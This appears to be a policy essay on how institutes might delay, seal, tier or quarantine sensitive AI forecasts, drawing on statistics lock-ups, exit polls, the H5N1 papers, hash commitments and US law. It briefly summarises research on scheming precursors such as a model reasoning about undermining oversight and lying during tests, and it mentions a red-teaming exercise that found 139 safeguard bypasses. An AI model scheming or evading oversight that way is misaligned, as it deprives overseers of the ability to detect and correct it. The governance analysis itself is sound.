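The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS to First Secretary of State* (2026) asks the government to end early access in these departments too. The society objects that figures arrive with a prepared press line, which makes the public suspect spin, and that early access makes ministers appear to control the data. The government had told the society it would review early access internally, but by August 2026 the society had not heard the outcome.

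In November 2025 the economic forecast from Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility appeared online before the Chancellor had presented the Budget it accompanied. HM Treasury's *Government publishes Budget Information Security Review* (2026) describes the response. Only officials on a named list can now see the most sensitive material, and the lists are shorter. Computer systems can block attachments, printing and downloads, and record who opens a document. The Treasury also plans to agree with the Bank of England on what to do after any future breach. An institute that quarantines AI forecasts could adopt most of these measures cheaply, including a plan for what to say if a forecast leaks.

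### The exit-poll quarantine room

American news organisations hold back exit polls because early results might affect people who haven't voted yet, as some French evidence on turnout suggests. The National Election Pool, a consortium formed by ABC, CBS, NBC, Fox, CNN and the Associated Press, pays for the polls. Its members don't reveal who is winning until voting ends, but for years other people revealed it earlier.

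The most damaging leak came in the 2004 presidential election. By mid-afternoon, partial results had reached several widely read websites and made it seem that John Kerry would win. PBS's *What went wrong* reported that this sent the stock market down sharply in the last hour of trading. The numbers were also wrong, and at 9:15 p.m. Eastern time the consortium still had Kerry ahead of George W. Bush by 51 to 48 percent, almost exactly the reverse of the final result.

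The consortium first decided to keep future exit-poll data even from its own members until 6 p.m., according to TVWeek's *NEP to Hold Exit-Polling Data Until 6 p.m* (2005). By the 2006 congressional elections, it had decided to let a few reporters study the results earlier, but only in a windowless "quarantine room". They would have to give up their mobile phones and could not call anyone until after 5 p.m., according to the Pew Research Center.

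The room seems to have worked at first. Slate, an online magazine that had published leaked exit polls before, had none to publish that day, according to NYU Journalism's *No Leaks for Slate*. Lawyers for the consortium's predecessor had stopped Slate in 2000 by threatening to sue, but such a threat works only against publishers the lawyers can identify and reach. If nobody in the room can send the numbers out, they can't leak from there to any website.

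The quarantine became much weaker at about 5 p.m. in New York, when the results went to journalists at the networks and other subscribers. HuffPost's *Looking for Presidential Exit Polls?* told readers to expect leaks after that time and to treat any "exit poll" that appeared earlier as probably bogus. It was then only 2 p.m. in California, where people could still vote for another six hours. The quarantine did at least last until after the New York stock market closed at 4 p.m.

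Most public descriptions of the room date from its early years, so the details may have changed. The harm from the delay is hard to find in any data, but it is probably small, because the public loses very little by waiting a few hours for an unreliable estimate of a result it will soon know.

### Release times, recipients and penalties

Announcing a release time in advance limits the delay and also stops people from drawing conclusions from the silence before it. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes nothing on a given day, nobody infers that the figures must be alarming, because the release date was already set. If the bureau chose each date after seeing the figures, traders would try to infer them from its silence. An institute could prevent similar guesswork about its AI forecasts by publishing them every quarter, on dates announced a year earlier.

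A short list of recipients limits leaks, but lists tend to grow. Pullinger complained about this in 2016, and the Treasury had to shorten its lists ten years later. Each new recipient usually has a sensible reason to ask, but the added risk of a leak falls on everyone. DSIT, Britain's technology department, publishes its recipients' job titles, which makes it harder to add people quietly. The same practice would suit quarantined AI forecasts, although the institute might have to withhold the list for a very sensitive forecast until release, because a list of cybersecurity officials could reveal the subject.

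Penalties are probably the weakest of the three. Groshen's remark suggests that the severe ones are rarely used, and they can't deter accidents like those at the Fed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Office for Budget Responsibility, which all had strong reasons to keep their numbers secret but put them online too early. Taking away phones and blocking downloads are more promising because they don't depend on catching anyone afterwards. But they suit a secret that lasts for an afternoon, not a 90-day review, because nobody can keep five reviewers in a closed room for that long.

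### Why an AI forecast is harder to delay

Most of these systems control when a scheduled number appears. People already know when an employment report will come out, so the agency only has to keep the figures secret. An AI forecast usually has no schedule, and even its existence may be sensitive. If a leading developer announced that it would publish an important forecast about AGI in 90 days, its rivals might react the same day, without waiting to read it.

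Outsiders can reproduce many AI forecasts from public data, but only the Bureau of Labor Statistics has the survey answers behind its employment figures. The Fed's staff forecasts are the closest parallel to AI forecasts, because private economists forecast the same economy and gradually became almost as good at it as the Fed's staff.

The rules for economic statistics also address a different harm, which is trading on early access to the figures. OMB accepts that markets may jump when employment figures come out at 8:30 a.m., as long as no trader sees them at 8:00. A lock-up is therefore a good model for preventing insider trading on an AI forecast. It does nothing to prevent a race between developers, because that harm comes from people reacting to the forecast after everyone has it.

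Exit polls are different because their publishers do want to prevent a reaction. Delay can achieve this because voting ends at a known hour, after which no voter can respond to the numbers. The Fed relies on its forecasts becoming outdated, since few traders care about its staff's inflation forecasts after five years. AI development has no such end point, and a delay long enough to make a forecast outdated would also make it useless as a warning. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would double 15 times in five years.

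## How can a forecast be held back and still be checked later?

An institute that doesn't want to publish a whole forecast can leave out the reasoning, report only that a probability has passed some level, or show the full version to a few vetted readers. It can also seal the forecast, so that outsiders can't read it yet but can later confirm that the author hasn't changed it. These methods protect different things, and an institute can combine them.

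### Cutting the reasoning or the exact number

Publishing a forecast without its reasoning warns the public while protecting a method or private data. Intelligence agencies similarly write "tearlines," which give the substance of a secret report without identifying its sources or methods. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, suggest that government AI safety institutes use tearlines when warning each other about dangerous capabilities.

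If an author publishes a forecast but withholds the data behind it, readers have to take the forecast on trust, and they may still be able to work out what was withheld. Suppose an institute extends a trend in time horizons, keeps only its test results private, and forecasts that time horizons will grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, within a year. That is 3.8 doublings, so any reader can work out that the private results imply a doubling every 3.2 months, faster than the four months in several public estimates. Rounding the forecast to a range of dates would hide the doubling time better than withholding the data.

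An institute reveals even less if it reports only that a probability has passed a threshold, for example that it now thinks automated AI research before 2030 is more likely than not. Pistillo and Stix mention a similar 2024 proposal by Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo for developers to confirm, without giving further detail, when models in development reach specific capabilities.

Threshold reports reveal more when an institute issues them regularly. If it answers "no" in March and "yes" in June, readers know that its estimate passed 50 percent in between. A "yes" can also cause more alarm than it should, because the institute would give the same answer at 51 percent as at 95 percent.

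### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed three tiers for sharing the results of tests that measure AI models' dangerous biological skills:

| Tier | Who sees the information | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, the models tested, overall results, the study's limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis |
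| 3 | People who need the information to reduce the risk, such as the model's developer | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test questions |

How widely evaluators share a result can depend on what they find. They would normally name the model they tested, but not if they had found a weakness in it that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon. They could share such a weakness more widely once the developer had fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months.

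Some experts want evaluators to publish more detail when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous skill, so that others can check the claim. When a model passes a danger threshold, researchers might publish only the overall level of risk, but a short report would then be a sign that the model had passed the threshold.

The Forum puts overall findings in the public tier, but the headline finding of an AI forecast is often a predicted date, which can be its most sensitive part. The main change forecasters would need to make is to let some headlines start in the second tier, with a fixed date for making them public. The Forum calls its tiers preliminary, and it is unclear how closely its member companies follow them.

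### Warning defenders before the public

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for reporting AI capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety or security, many of which also have protective uses. The researchers interviewed 66 experts and based the system loosely on how software flaws are disclosed. Developers, outside evaluators and other "finders" would report a capability to a coordinator, ideally in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and firms that make DNA to order. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability.

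In one of their scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The coordinator tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which confirms the result. The developer tightens its security and helps agencies use the model to find flaws so they can be fixed. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but attacks using it achieve very little.

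This works only if attackers don't know about the capability or can't access a system that has it. A forecast involves no system that could be locked away, so only secrecy can protect it. There is also no system to test, so a coordinator would need staff who could judge the evidence and the forecaster's past record. The coordinator would also need a publication deadline, because "as much time as possible" could otherwise allow the forecast to be withheld indefinitely.

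O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies afraid of liability might report too much and overwhelm the coordinator. That danger is probably greater with forecasts, which take much less work to produce than test results.

The full system does not appear to exist. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen reporting requirements. The requirements they wanted to strengthen came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The confidential reports in the FRONTIER Act were still only proposed in July 2026. Anthropic's Glasswing programme resembles the later part of the scenario, but Anthropic set it up itself.

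### Reporting the steps towards a dangerous capability

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want developers to give warnings earlier. They break each dangerous capability down into precursory capabilities, the simpler skills it requires. For example, a burglar emptying a vault must be able to pick locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires being able to hold them.

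The AI example is scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The earliest precursors include the system reasoning about itself. Later ones include reasoning that it needs to undermine oversight, and then lying about its goals during tests. These precursors form a series of zones leading to a red line, beyond which the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

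Developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as their own tests revealed it. The institute would guard the report more tightly the closer the skill was to the red line, and could classify the report if necessary. Pistillo and Stix accept that disclosure could encourage a race between developers, but think a neutral recipient that keeps reports confidential would reduce this risk.

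These reports resemble forecasts because they warn that a model may be getting closer to a red line. But a model can have several precursors and never acquire the rest, and the zones don't indicate how long the remaining steps will take. To work for forecasts, the scheme would need probabilities and dates. It would also need a rule for eventual publication, because it covers only sharing with trusted recipients, and classified reports can be exempt from freedom of information requests.

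Parts of the scheme already existed when Pistillo and Stix wrote their paper. The UK's institute had shared its test results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart, and several developers had listed precursors of dangerous autonomy in their safety policies. It is unclear whether anyone has adopted a common set of zones.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the law's condition for high-impact capabilities, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The second case requires developers to report a kind of forecast about their own models, but the rule doesn't require anyone to delay publishing one.

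### Sealing a forecast

*Applied Cryptography* (Schneier, 1996) uses an example to explain the purpose of sealing a prediction. A stockbroker, Alice, wants to convince an investor, Bob, that she can pick winning stocks. If she tells him this month's picks, he can buy them without paying her. If she shows him last month's, he can't tell whether she changed them after seeing how the stocks did. Similarly, if an institute withholds an AI forecast and later claims to have been right, readers can't tell whether it changed the forecast after the fact.

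The solution uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and adding a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the fingerprint to the text, or to find two texts that share one. An author can seal a forecast in five steps:

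1. Write the final text, including the probability, the deadline and how to judge the outcome.
2. Generate a long random string and add it to the text.
3. Run both through the hash function.
4. Publish the fingerprint somewhere that shows the date and doesn't allow the author to edit it.
5. On the reveal date, publish the text and the random string, so that anyone can run them through the same function and compare fingerprints.

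Without the random string, readers could guess the forecast. Suppose they know that an institute always uses the same sentence and changes only the month and the percentage. With 240 possible months and 101 whole percentages, there are 24,240 possible forecasts. An ordinary computer can hash all of them in less than a second and see which one matches. A random string of 128 bits makes this search impractical, because even at a trillion guesses per second, trying every possible string with just one forecast would take about ten billion billion years.

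A deliberately slow hash function is a weaker defence, because even if each guess took a second, an attacker could try all 24,240 forecasts in under seven hours. *Hashmarks*, a proposal for testing sensitive knowledge without revealing the correct answers, uses this kind of function.

The choice of hash function also matters, because a weak one can let a forecaster prepare several predictions with the same fingerprint and later reveal whichever was right. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) showed that an old function called MD5 was no longer safe for this reason in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*. In November 2007, they announced that a PlayStation 3 had correctly predicted the winner, but published only the prediction's fingerprint, supposedly to avoid influencing voters. They had prepared 12 different predictions with that fingerprint, as CWI's *PlayStation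 3 used to predict next US president* explains.

An author who plans to redact a forecast should fingerprint each part separately. Deleting any text changes a report's fingerprint, so the fingerprint of the full report can't be used to verify a redacted version.

### Preventing authors from revealing only their successes

A fingerprint shows that an author wrote a forecast by a certain date, but not how many others the author wrote. A forecaster could seal ten predictions, each with a different year for the arrival of AGI, and later open only the correct one. A public register that lists every sealed forecast would expose this. Each entry also needs a reveal date, or the author can always claim it is too early to open the failed forecasts.

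The effect on a forecaster's apparent record can be large. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A sealed 70 percent forecast scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster seals many 70 percent forecasts and 70 percent of the events happen. Her average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she opens only the successes, her average appears to be 0.09. A register could remove this advantage by assigning a score of 1, the worst possible, to every forecast that its author fails to open. Threshold reports are harder to score. If an author says only "more likely than not" and the event happens, the score could be anything from 0 to almost 0.25.

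Several existing tools partly do this. In *Sealed predictions*, George describes a free web app by a pseudonymous AI worker. Each entry has a public description, a secret claim and a reveal date. The app publishes each claim's fingerprint, prevents users from deleting claims and opens them automatically on the reveal date. But George could decrypt claims early, and the app sends each claim to an OpenAI tool that checks for offensive content. The app is therefore a poor choice for sensitive forecasts about OpenAI or its rivals.

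Researchers who register their study plans on the Open Science Framework can keep a registration private for up to four years, after which it becomes public by default, according to the site's *Account and Security FAQ’s*. The Center for Open Science, which runs the site, will make its public project pages read-only in February 2027 but says that registrations will continue as before. Forecasters could store the text and random string in a private registration and list the fingerprint on a separate public register.

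Time-lock encryption could in theory open a forecast without anyone's cooperation. One form requires a long computation to open the file. A participant in *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions* thought this impractical in a web browser, because locking a prediction for years might take hours or days of computing on a powerful chip. Another form divides the key among several keepers, who could conspire to open it early. It is simpler to leave copies with two independent keepers told to publish on the reveal date. The copies also protect against the author losing the random string.

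The person who asked that question wanted a way for people to get credit for dangerous ideas about building AGI without publishing them. Sealing suits that purpose well, but it is much less useful for a warning, because nobody can prepare for a forecast they can't read. The title on the register should be vague, because even a forecast's existence can be sensitive.

### Markers for AI training data

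An author may want people to read a forecast but keep it out of AI training data. One reason is that Tice and colleagues found that discussion of AI in training text affected how models behaved. The usual method is to add a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for when deciding which documents to exclude. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, popularised these strings in 2022 as a way to keep its tests out of training data.

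Developers have no general duty to respect these markers, and the evidence suggests that they often fail to exclude marked documents from training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, the BIG-bench string appeared in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) reports that GPT-4's base model also recalled large parts of the code for four of 19 BIG-bench tasks.

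A model that knows the string hasn't necessarily trained on the tests, because people also quote the string when discussing it. Models can also complete passages that were removed from their training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), new models trained after the removal could still complete about 40 percent of the passages, often because near-copies remained or the text followed an obvious pattern. A random string has no such pattern, so a model that completes one must have seen it somewhere.

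Google has chosen to filter out documents that contain the text of test questions, rather than documents that contain canary strings. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argued that this works better because it also catches copies without the string. That may be right for tests, but the method would not catch an AI forecast, which contains no test questions. News articles about the forecast would usually leave out the canary string, so filtering by string would miss most of them.

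Encryption gives stronger protection. *BetterBench* (2024) suggests that test designers can encrypt their files and publish the key, which stops ordinary web crawlers from reading them. It repeats a warning that compressing files without a key is not enough, because some crawlers unpack them automatically. Encryption with a published key could suit a technical appendix about how developers monitor their models, but it would be a poor way to publish the forecast itself, since most people wouldn't bother to decrypt it.

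Markers can also help detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026) attaches one to every item in a private dataset, then searches models' output for exact and near matches. But its public files contain the same marker, so a match usually won't show which source the model learned from. An institute that quarantines a forecast could put a different marker in each reviewer's copy.

### An illustration, from first draft to release

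In this invented example, a researcher at an institute drafts a forecast on 1 February 2027. She gives an 80 percent probability that AI research will be largely automated within a year, meaning that AI systems complete at least 80 percent of the research projects at one of five named companies without human help. Three named experts will judge the outcome. Her draft relies on test results that a developer shared in confidence, and an appendix describes a promising training technique.

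A colleague who didn't work on the forecast does the triage that day, using a written checklist. It covers who might react dangerously, whether outsiders could reach the same conclusion from public data, and who could use extra time to reduce the harm. It also gives examples of what belongs at each level of secrecy. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) criticises Conjecture's policy for leaving the choice of level largely to its coordinator's discretion.

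The colleague sends the forecast to restricted review because it depends on confidential results and because a delay would give government testers a few weeks to prepare. The institute limits delays to a tenth of the time remaining before the predicted event, so this delay can last at most 36 days and the public version is due on 9 March.

Five reviewers receive individually marked copies and agree not to trade on the forecast or pass it on. One works for the government's testing body and may warn colleagues there immediately. The reviewers can recommend changes but can't extend the delay. They find that the researcher counted some projects twice, so she lowers the probability to 70 percent. She also removes the training technique from the public version and rounds several figures, so that readers can't work out the developer's confidential results.

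On 15 February the institute seals the public version and the appendix separately, each with its own random string. It also seals the original 80 percent draft and labels it superseded, so that nobody can later present it as the official forecast. The register shows only entry numbers, fingerprints and reveal dates. Two outside keepers hold copies of everything. If the forecast leaks, they publish the public version the same day.

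Nothing leaks, and on 9 March the keepers publish the public version and its random string. Readers confirm that the fingerprint matches, which proves that the institute didn't adjust its forecast after another company released a powerful new model in late February. Readers could have scored the forecast without the seal, because the outcome is still almost 11 months away. The testers have had several weeks to prepare, but any developer inclined to race because of the forecast can now start.

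The superseded draft and the appendix are due to open in February 2028, unless someone justifies keeping the appendix sealed. If AI research has been largely automated by then, the published forecast will score 0.09 and the original draft 0.04 (lower is better), so the review will have made the forecast slightly worse. If it hasn't, the scores will be 0.49 and 0.64, and the review will have improved the forecast. The institute would need many such pairs to learn whether its reviews usually improve its forecasts.

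## Who may order a delay, and what limits that power?

When forecasters decide separately whether to publish, a harmful forecast gets out as soon as one of them misjudges it. An outside authority could prevent this, but it might also make mistakes or suppress a forecast that embarrasses it. US constitutional law bars the government from ordering most authors to delay publication. Employers, funders and companies that share private data can more easily require a delay, but only from people who have signed an agreement with them.

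### Several authors with the same forecast

Suppose ten well-meaning institutes independently reach the same forecast, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each decides independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly publishing, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one publishes. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

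In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action, and each estimate contains a random error. The errors are as likely to be too low as too high. If p is the chance that one person wrongly thinks a harmful action is worthwhile, the chance that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

When the true value of publishing is −1 and the errors in authors' estimates have a standard deviation of 1, a single author has a 16 percent chance of publishing. The chance that at least one author publishes is about 50 percent with four authors and 82 percent with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, because the author with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for everyone.

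An author who knows about the problem can correct for it by requiring a larger expected benefit before publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the threshold for a case where the true values average zero and vary as much as the errors do. A lone author should publish if her estimate is above 0. With two authors facing the same choice, each should publish only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. But an author often can't tell how many others have reached the same forecast, and asking them could reveal the forecast.

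The 65 percent figure also depends on the ten institutes making their mistakes independently. Forecasters read the same data and often know each other, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten followed the advice of one consultant who had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the risk would fall back to 10 percent.

### When one person decides for everyone

The simplest way to avoid the unilateralist's curse is to let one person decide. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, considers a rule under which only the tallest person able to act may do so. This removes the curse, but it offers no protection if that person is biased or wrong.

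The table compares four ways of deciding. It assumes that each person or group has a 10 percent chance of misjudging any forecast, whether harmful or useful, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who decides | Chance that a harmful forecast gets out | Chance that a useful forecast stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Each of ten groups for itself | 65% | Almost zero |
| One person for all ten | 10% | 10% |
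| A majority of five reviewers | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five reviewers, any of whom can block publication | 0.001% | 41% |

When ten groups each decide for themselves whether to publish, a useful forecast almost always comes out, because all ten would have to misjudge it to keep it back. If any reviewer can block publication, however, a single misjudgment is enough to stop a useful forecast. Bostrom and colleagues treat this kind of veto as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the United Nations Security Council as an example.

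Majority voting looks best, but it depends most on reviewers judging independently. Five reviewers who hear the same one-sided briefing may all make the same mistake. The figures also depend on reviewers being honest. An official who blocks every forecast that makes her department look bad will wrongly block nearly all the useful ones among them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical essay, cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that the historical record does not clearly support their advice to conform. People who acted alone brought about much of what others later recognised as progress. This is a reason to keep any compulsory delay short, since a dissenter who has to wait 30 days can still speak afterwards.

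### Four possible deciders

The author's own organisation knows the forecast best and can decide within a day. Its employees must follow its rule, but the organisation adopts the rule voluntarily and can waive it. The internal policies at Epoch and Conjecture work this way. An organisation may also want the attention that an alarming forecast brings, or fear upsetting a company that gives it data, and it has no control over the other nine institutes.

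A review board shared by several institutes could address the unilateralist's curse. It would see when several members had reached the same forecast and could set one release date for them all. The members would have to bind themselves by contract, or the least cautious could leave whenever it disagreed. They would also have to show unpublished work to reviewers who might be competitors.

A funder can make a delay a condition of a grant. Research contracts already commonly let a company that pays for university work review a paper for a month or two before publication, usually to protect patents. The funder can enforce the condition by withdrawing money, but this has little effect on an author who no longer needs it. A funder that has invested in AI companies would also have a financial interest in whether a forecast is delayed.

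A government can impose a delay on people who have not signed any agreement, and it can warn its own defenders before the forecast is published. It also has the most reason to hide forecasts of its own failures.

### The H5N1 papers

The best-documented test of a review board for dangerous knowledge involved H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread between humans. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

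US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for its opinion. The board had no legal power over publication, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains. In December 2011 it unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the possible benefits for vaccines and for monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk that somebody would make a weapon.

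The board wanted the journals to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, the board's chair said people with a legitimate need to know should still get those details. The proposed tiered access had no end date.

The advice lasted about three months. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In late March the US board read revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made clearer what the experiments had shown, including that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board had also heard more about how knowing the mutations could help people monitoring outbreaks. Officials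 had not found a workable way to give the full details only to approved researchers.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, about four and a half months after the board's first advice, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after it. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send his revised paper abroad. Unlike the American board, the Dutch authorities claimed a legal power to stop him.

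Critics disagreed about which decision was the mistake. The virologist Peter Palese argued against redaction because other scientists need the details to build on a result. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that the case for publication presented at the March meeting was one-sided. Two years later, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge, found in *H5N1* that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

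Both readings are partly right. The delay gave the authors time to correct a misleading impression of how deadly Fouchier's virus was, which is a benefit of review. But the board's December vote rested partly on that impression, so the experts' unanimity was less reliable than it looked. Independent reviewers would rarely all be wrong by chance, but these reviewers had read the same unclear manuscripts.

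An AI forecast would probably be harder for such a board to handle. The board could separate the finding from the methods, and Fouchier had already announced the finding at a conference in September 2011. With a forecast, the finding itself may be the dangerous part. The two journals also agreed to wait, whereas a forecaster can post a predicted date online without asking an editor.

### What US law allows

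An order that forbids someone to publish is called a prior restraint, and American courts are more hostile to it than to punishment after publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this law to a scheme under which the government would classify AI research. The paper supports restrictions on dangerous AI but concludes that courts would presume the scheme unconstitutional. To defend it, the government would have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety.

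Few forecasts could meet that test. A forecast of "AGI by 2029" does harm only if executives believe it, change their plans and then neglect safety, so the harm is neither direct nor immediate. A forecast that explained how a filter against biological weapons was about to fail would come closer. A ban limited to 90 days would burden the author less, but it would still be a prior restraint.

Forecasts also seem better protected than software. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export licence before sharing an encryption program he had written as an academic project. A federal district court agreed that his code was speech. Mark and Scher note that the case set no binding precedent, and they think the law on software remains unsettled. An essay predicting the date of AGI is plainly speech, so its author wouldn't first have to prove that it is. Corporate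 research may get weaker protection than academic work.

In March 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to bar *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The staff had worked out the mechanism on their own, but the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone produces it. About six months later a newspaper printed similar material, the government dropped the case, and the article appeared. Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of unilateral action, since four governments were thought to know the secret and all had kept it. The case also illustrates that a court order achieves little once somebody outside the case has the same information.

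Ordinary classification is much narrower, covering information that the government owns, controls or has paid someone to produce for it. An intelligence agency can stop its analysts from publishing a classified forecast, but it can't classify a similar one that an outsider has worked out from public data. Mark and Scher regard the Atomic Energy Act as a model for AI research, but Congress would have to pass a new law to copy it.

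Contracts are the most dependable tool, because people can agree to limit their own speech. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 without submitting it for the review his employment agreement required. The government didn't claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from it. Private employers rely on nondisclosure agreements and trade secret law, which can cover a company's internal predictions and the results they are based on.

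| Legal tool | Whom it binds | Could it delay a forecast by an independent author who used only public data? |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or new secrecy law | Anyone within US jurisdiction | Only if the government could show direct, immediate and irreparable harm |
| Ordinary classification | People with access to government secrets | No |
| Grant or data-sharing contract | Whoever signed it | Only if the author had agreed to a delay |
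| Employment agreement or trade secret law | Staff, and others who received the secrets | No |

Almost no one can order an independent forecaster in the United States to delay a forecast unless she accepts conditions in exchange for something she wants, such as a grant or a developer's unpublished results. Conditions on access to unpublished results are well targeted, because outsiders can't easily reproduce forecasts that use them.

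### Confidential reports under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers to give the state information that isn't made public. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

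Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of incidents, with the details combined and anonymised.

Risk assessments look ahead, so some of these confidential summaries will contain something close to a forecast. SB 53 doesn't require a company to delay publishing an assessment, and the company may release it to everyone on the day it submits the summary. The summaries are a form of tiered access with no mandatory delay or default release.

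Under SB 53, a developer also can't use a contract to stop employees who work on serious safety risks from reporting a substantial danger to state or federal authorities. Such an employee could take an internal forecast of such a danger to the attorney general despite a nondisclosure agreement, but the law gives no general right to post it online.

### The June 2026 order on AI models

The closest thing to a federal waiting period applies to AI models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It asks agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide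 which models qualify.

An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order states that its section on models does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security points out that the president could not have imposed either without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. The order doesn't mention forecasts, so it doesn't stop a company that joins the framework, or an institute that doesn't build models, from publishing predictions.

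The framework is secret. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a separate voluntary accord and set dates for audits and internal controls (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), commitments that also concern models.

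Several critics think the review is officially voluntary but compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto system of compulsory approval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agrees. They base this on events in the weeks after the order, when the government used an export control order to shut off Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected organisations for two weeks. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) suggests that companies complied because resisting would have hurt them more.

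This matters for forecasts even though the order doesn't cover them. A company that needs officials' goodwill to release its next model has a reason to hold back a prediction they would dislike. Officials wouldn't have to issue an order that a court could review.

### The unpublished red-teaming study

The US government has already withheld AI research without giving a public reason. In October 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, ran a two-day red-teaming exercise with a company called Humane Intelligence at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers tried to make AI systems misbehave and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the finished report.

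Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the study was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. One participant suspected hostility to research on diversity. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the allegation rests on unnamed sources. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had also been "very difficult" under President Biden.

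The report contained test results rather than forecasts, but it shows how easily someone could cite safety to withhold a document for political reasons. It might be reasonable to keep a list of 139 ways to defeat safeguards private while the companies repair those safeguards. If somebody in 2024 had recorded that reason and set a release date, outsiders could now check whether the report was withheld for safety or for politics.

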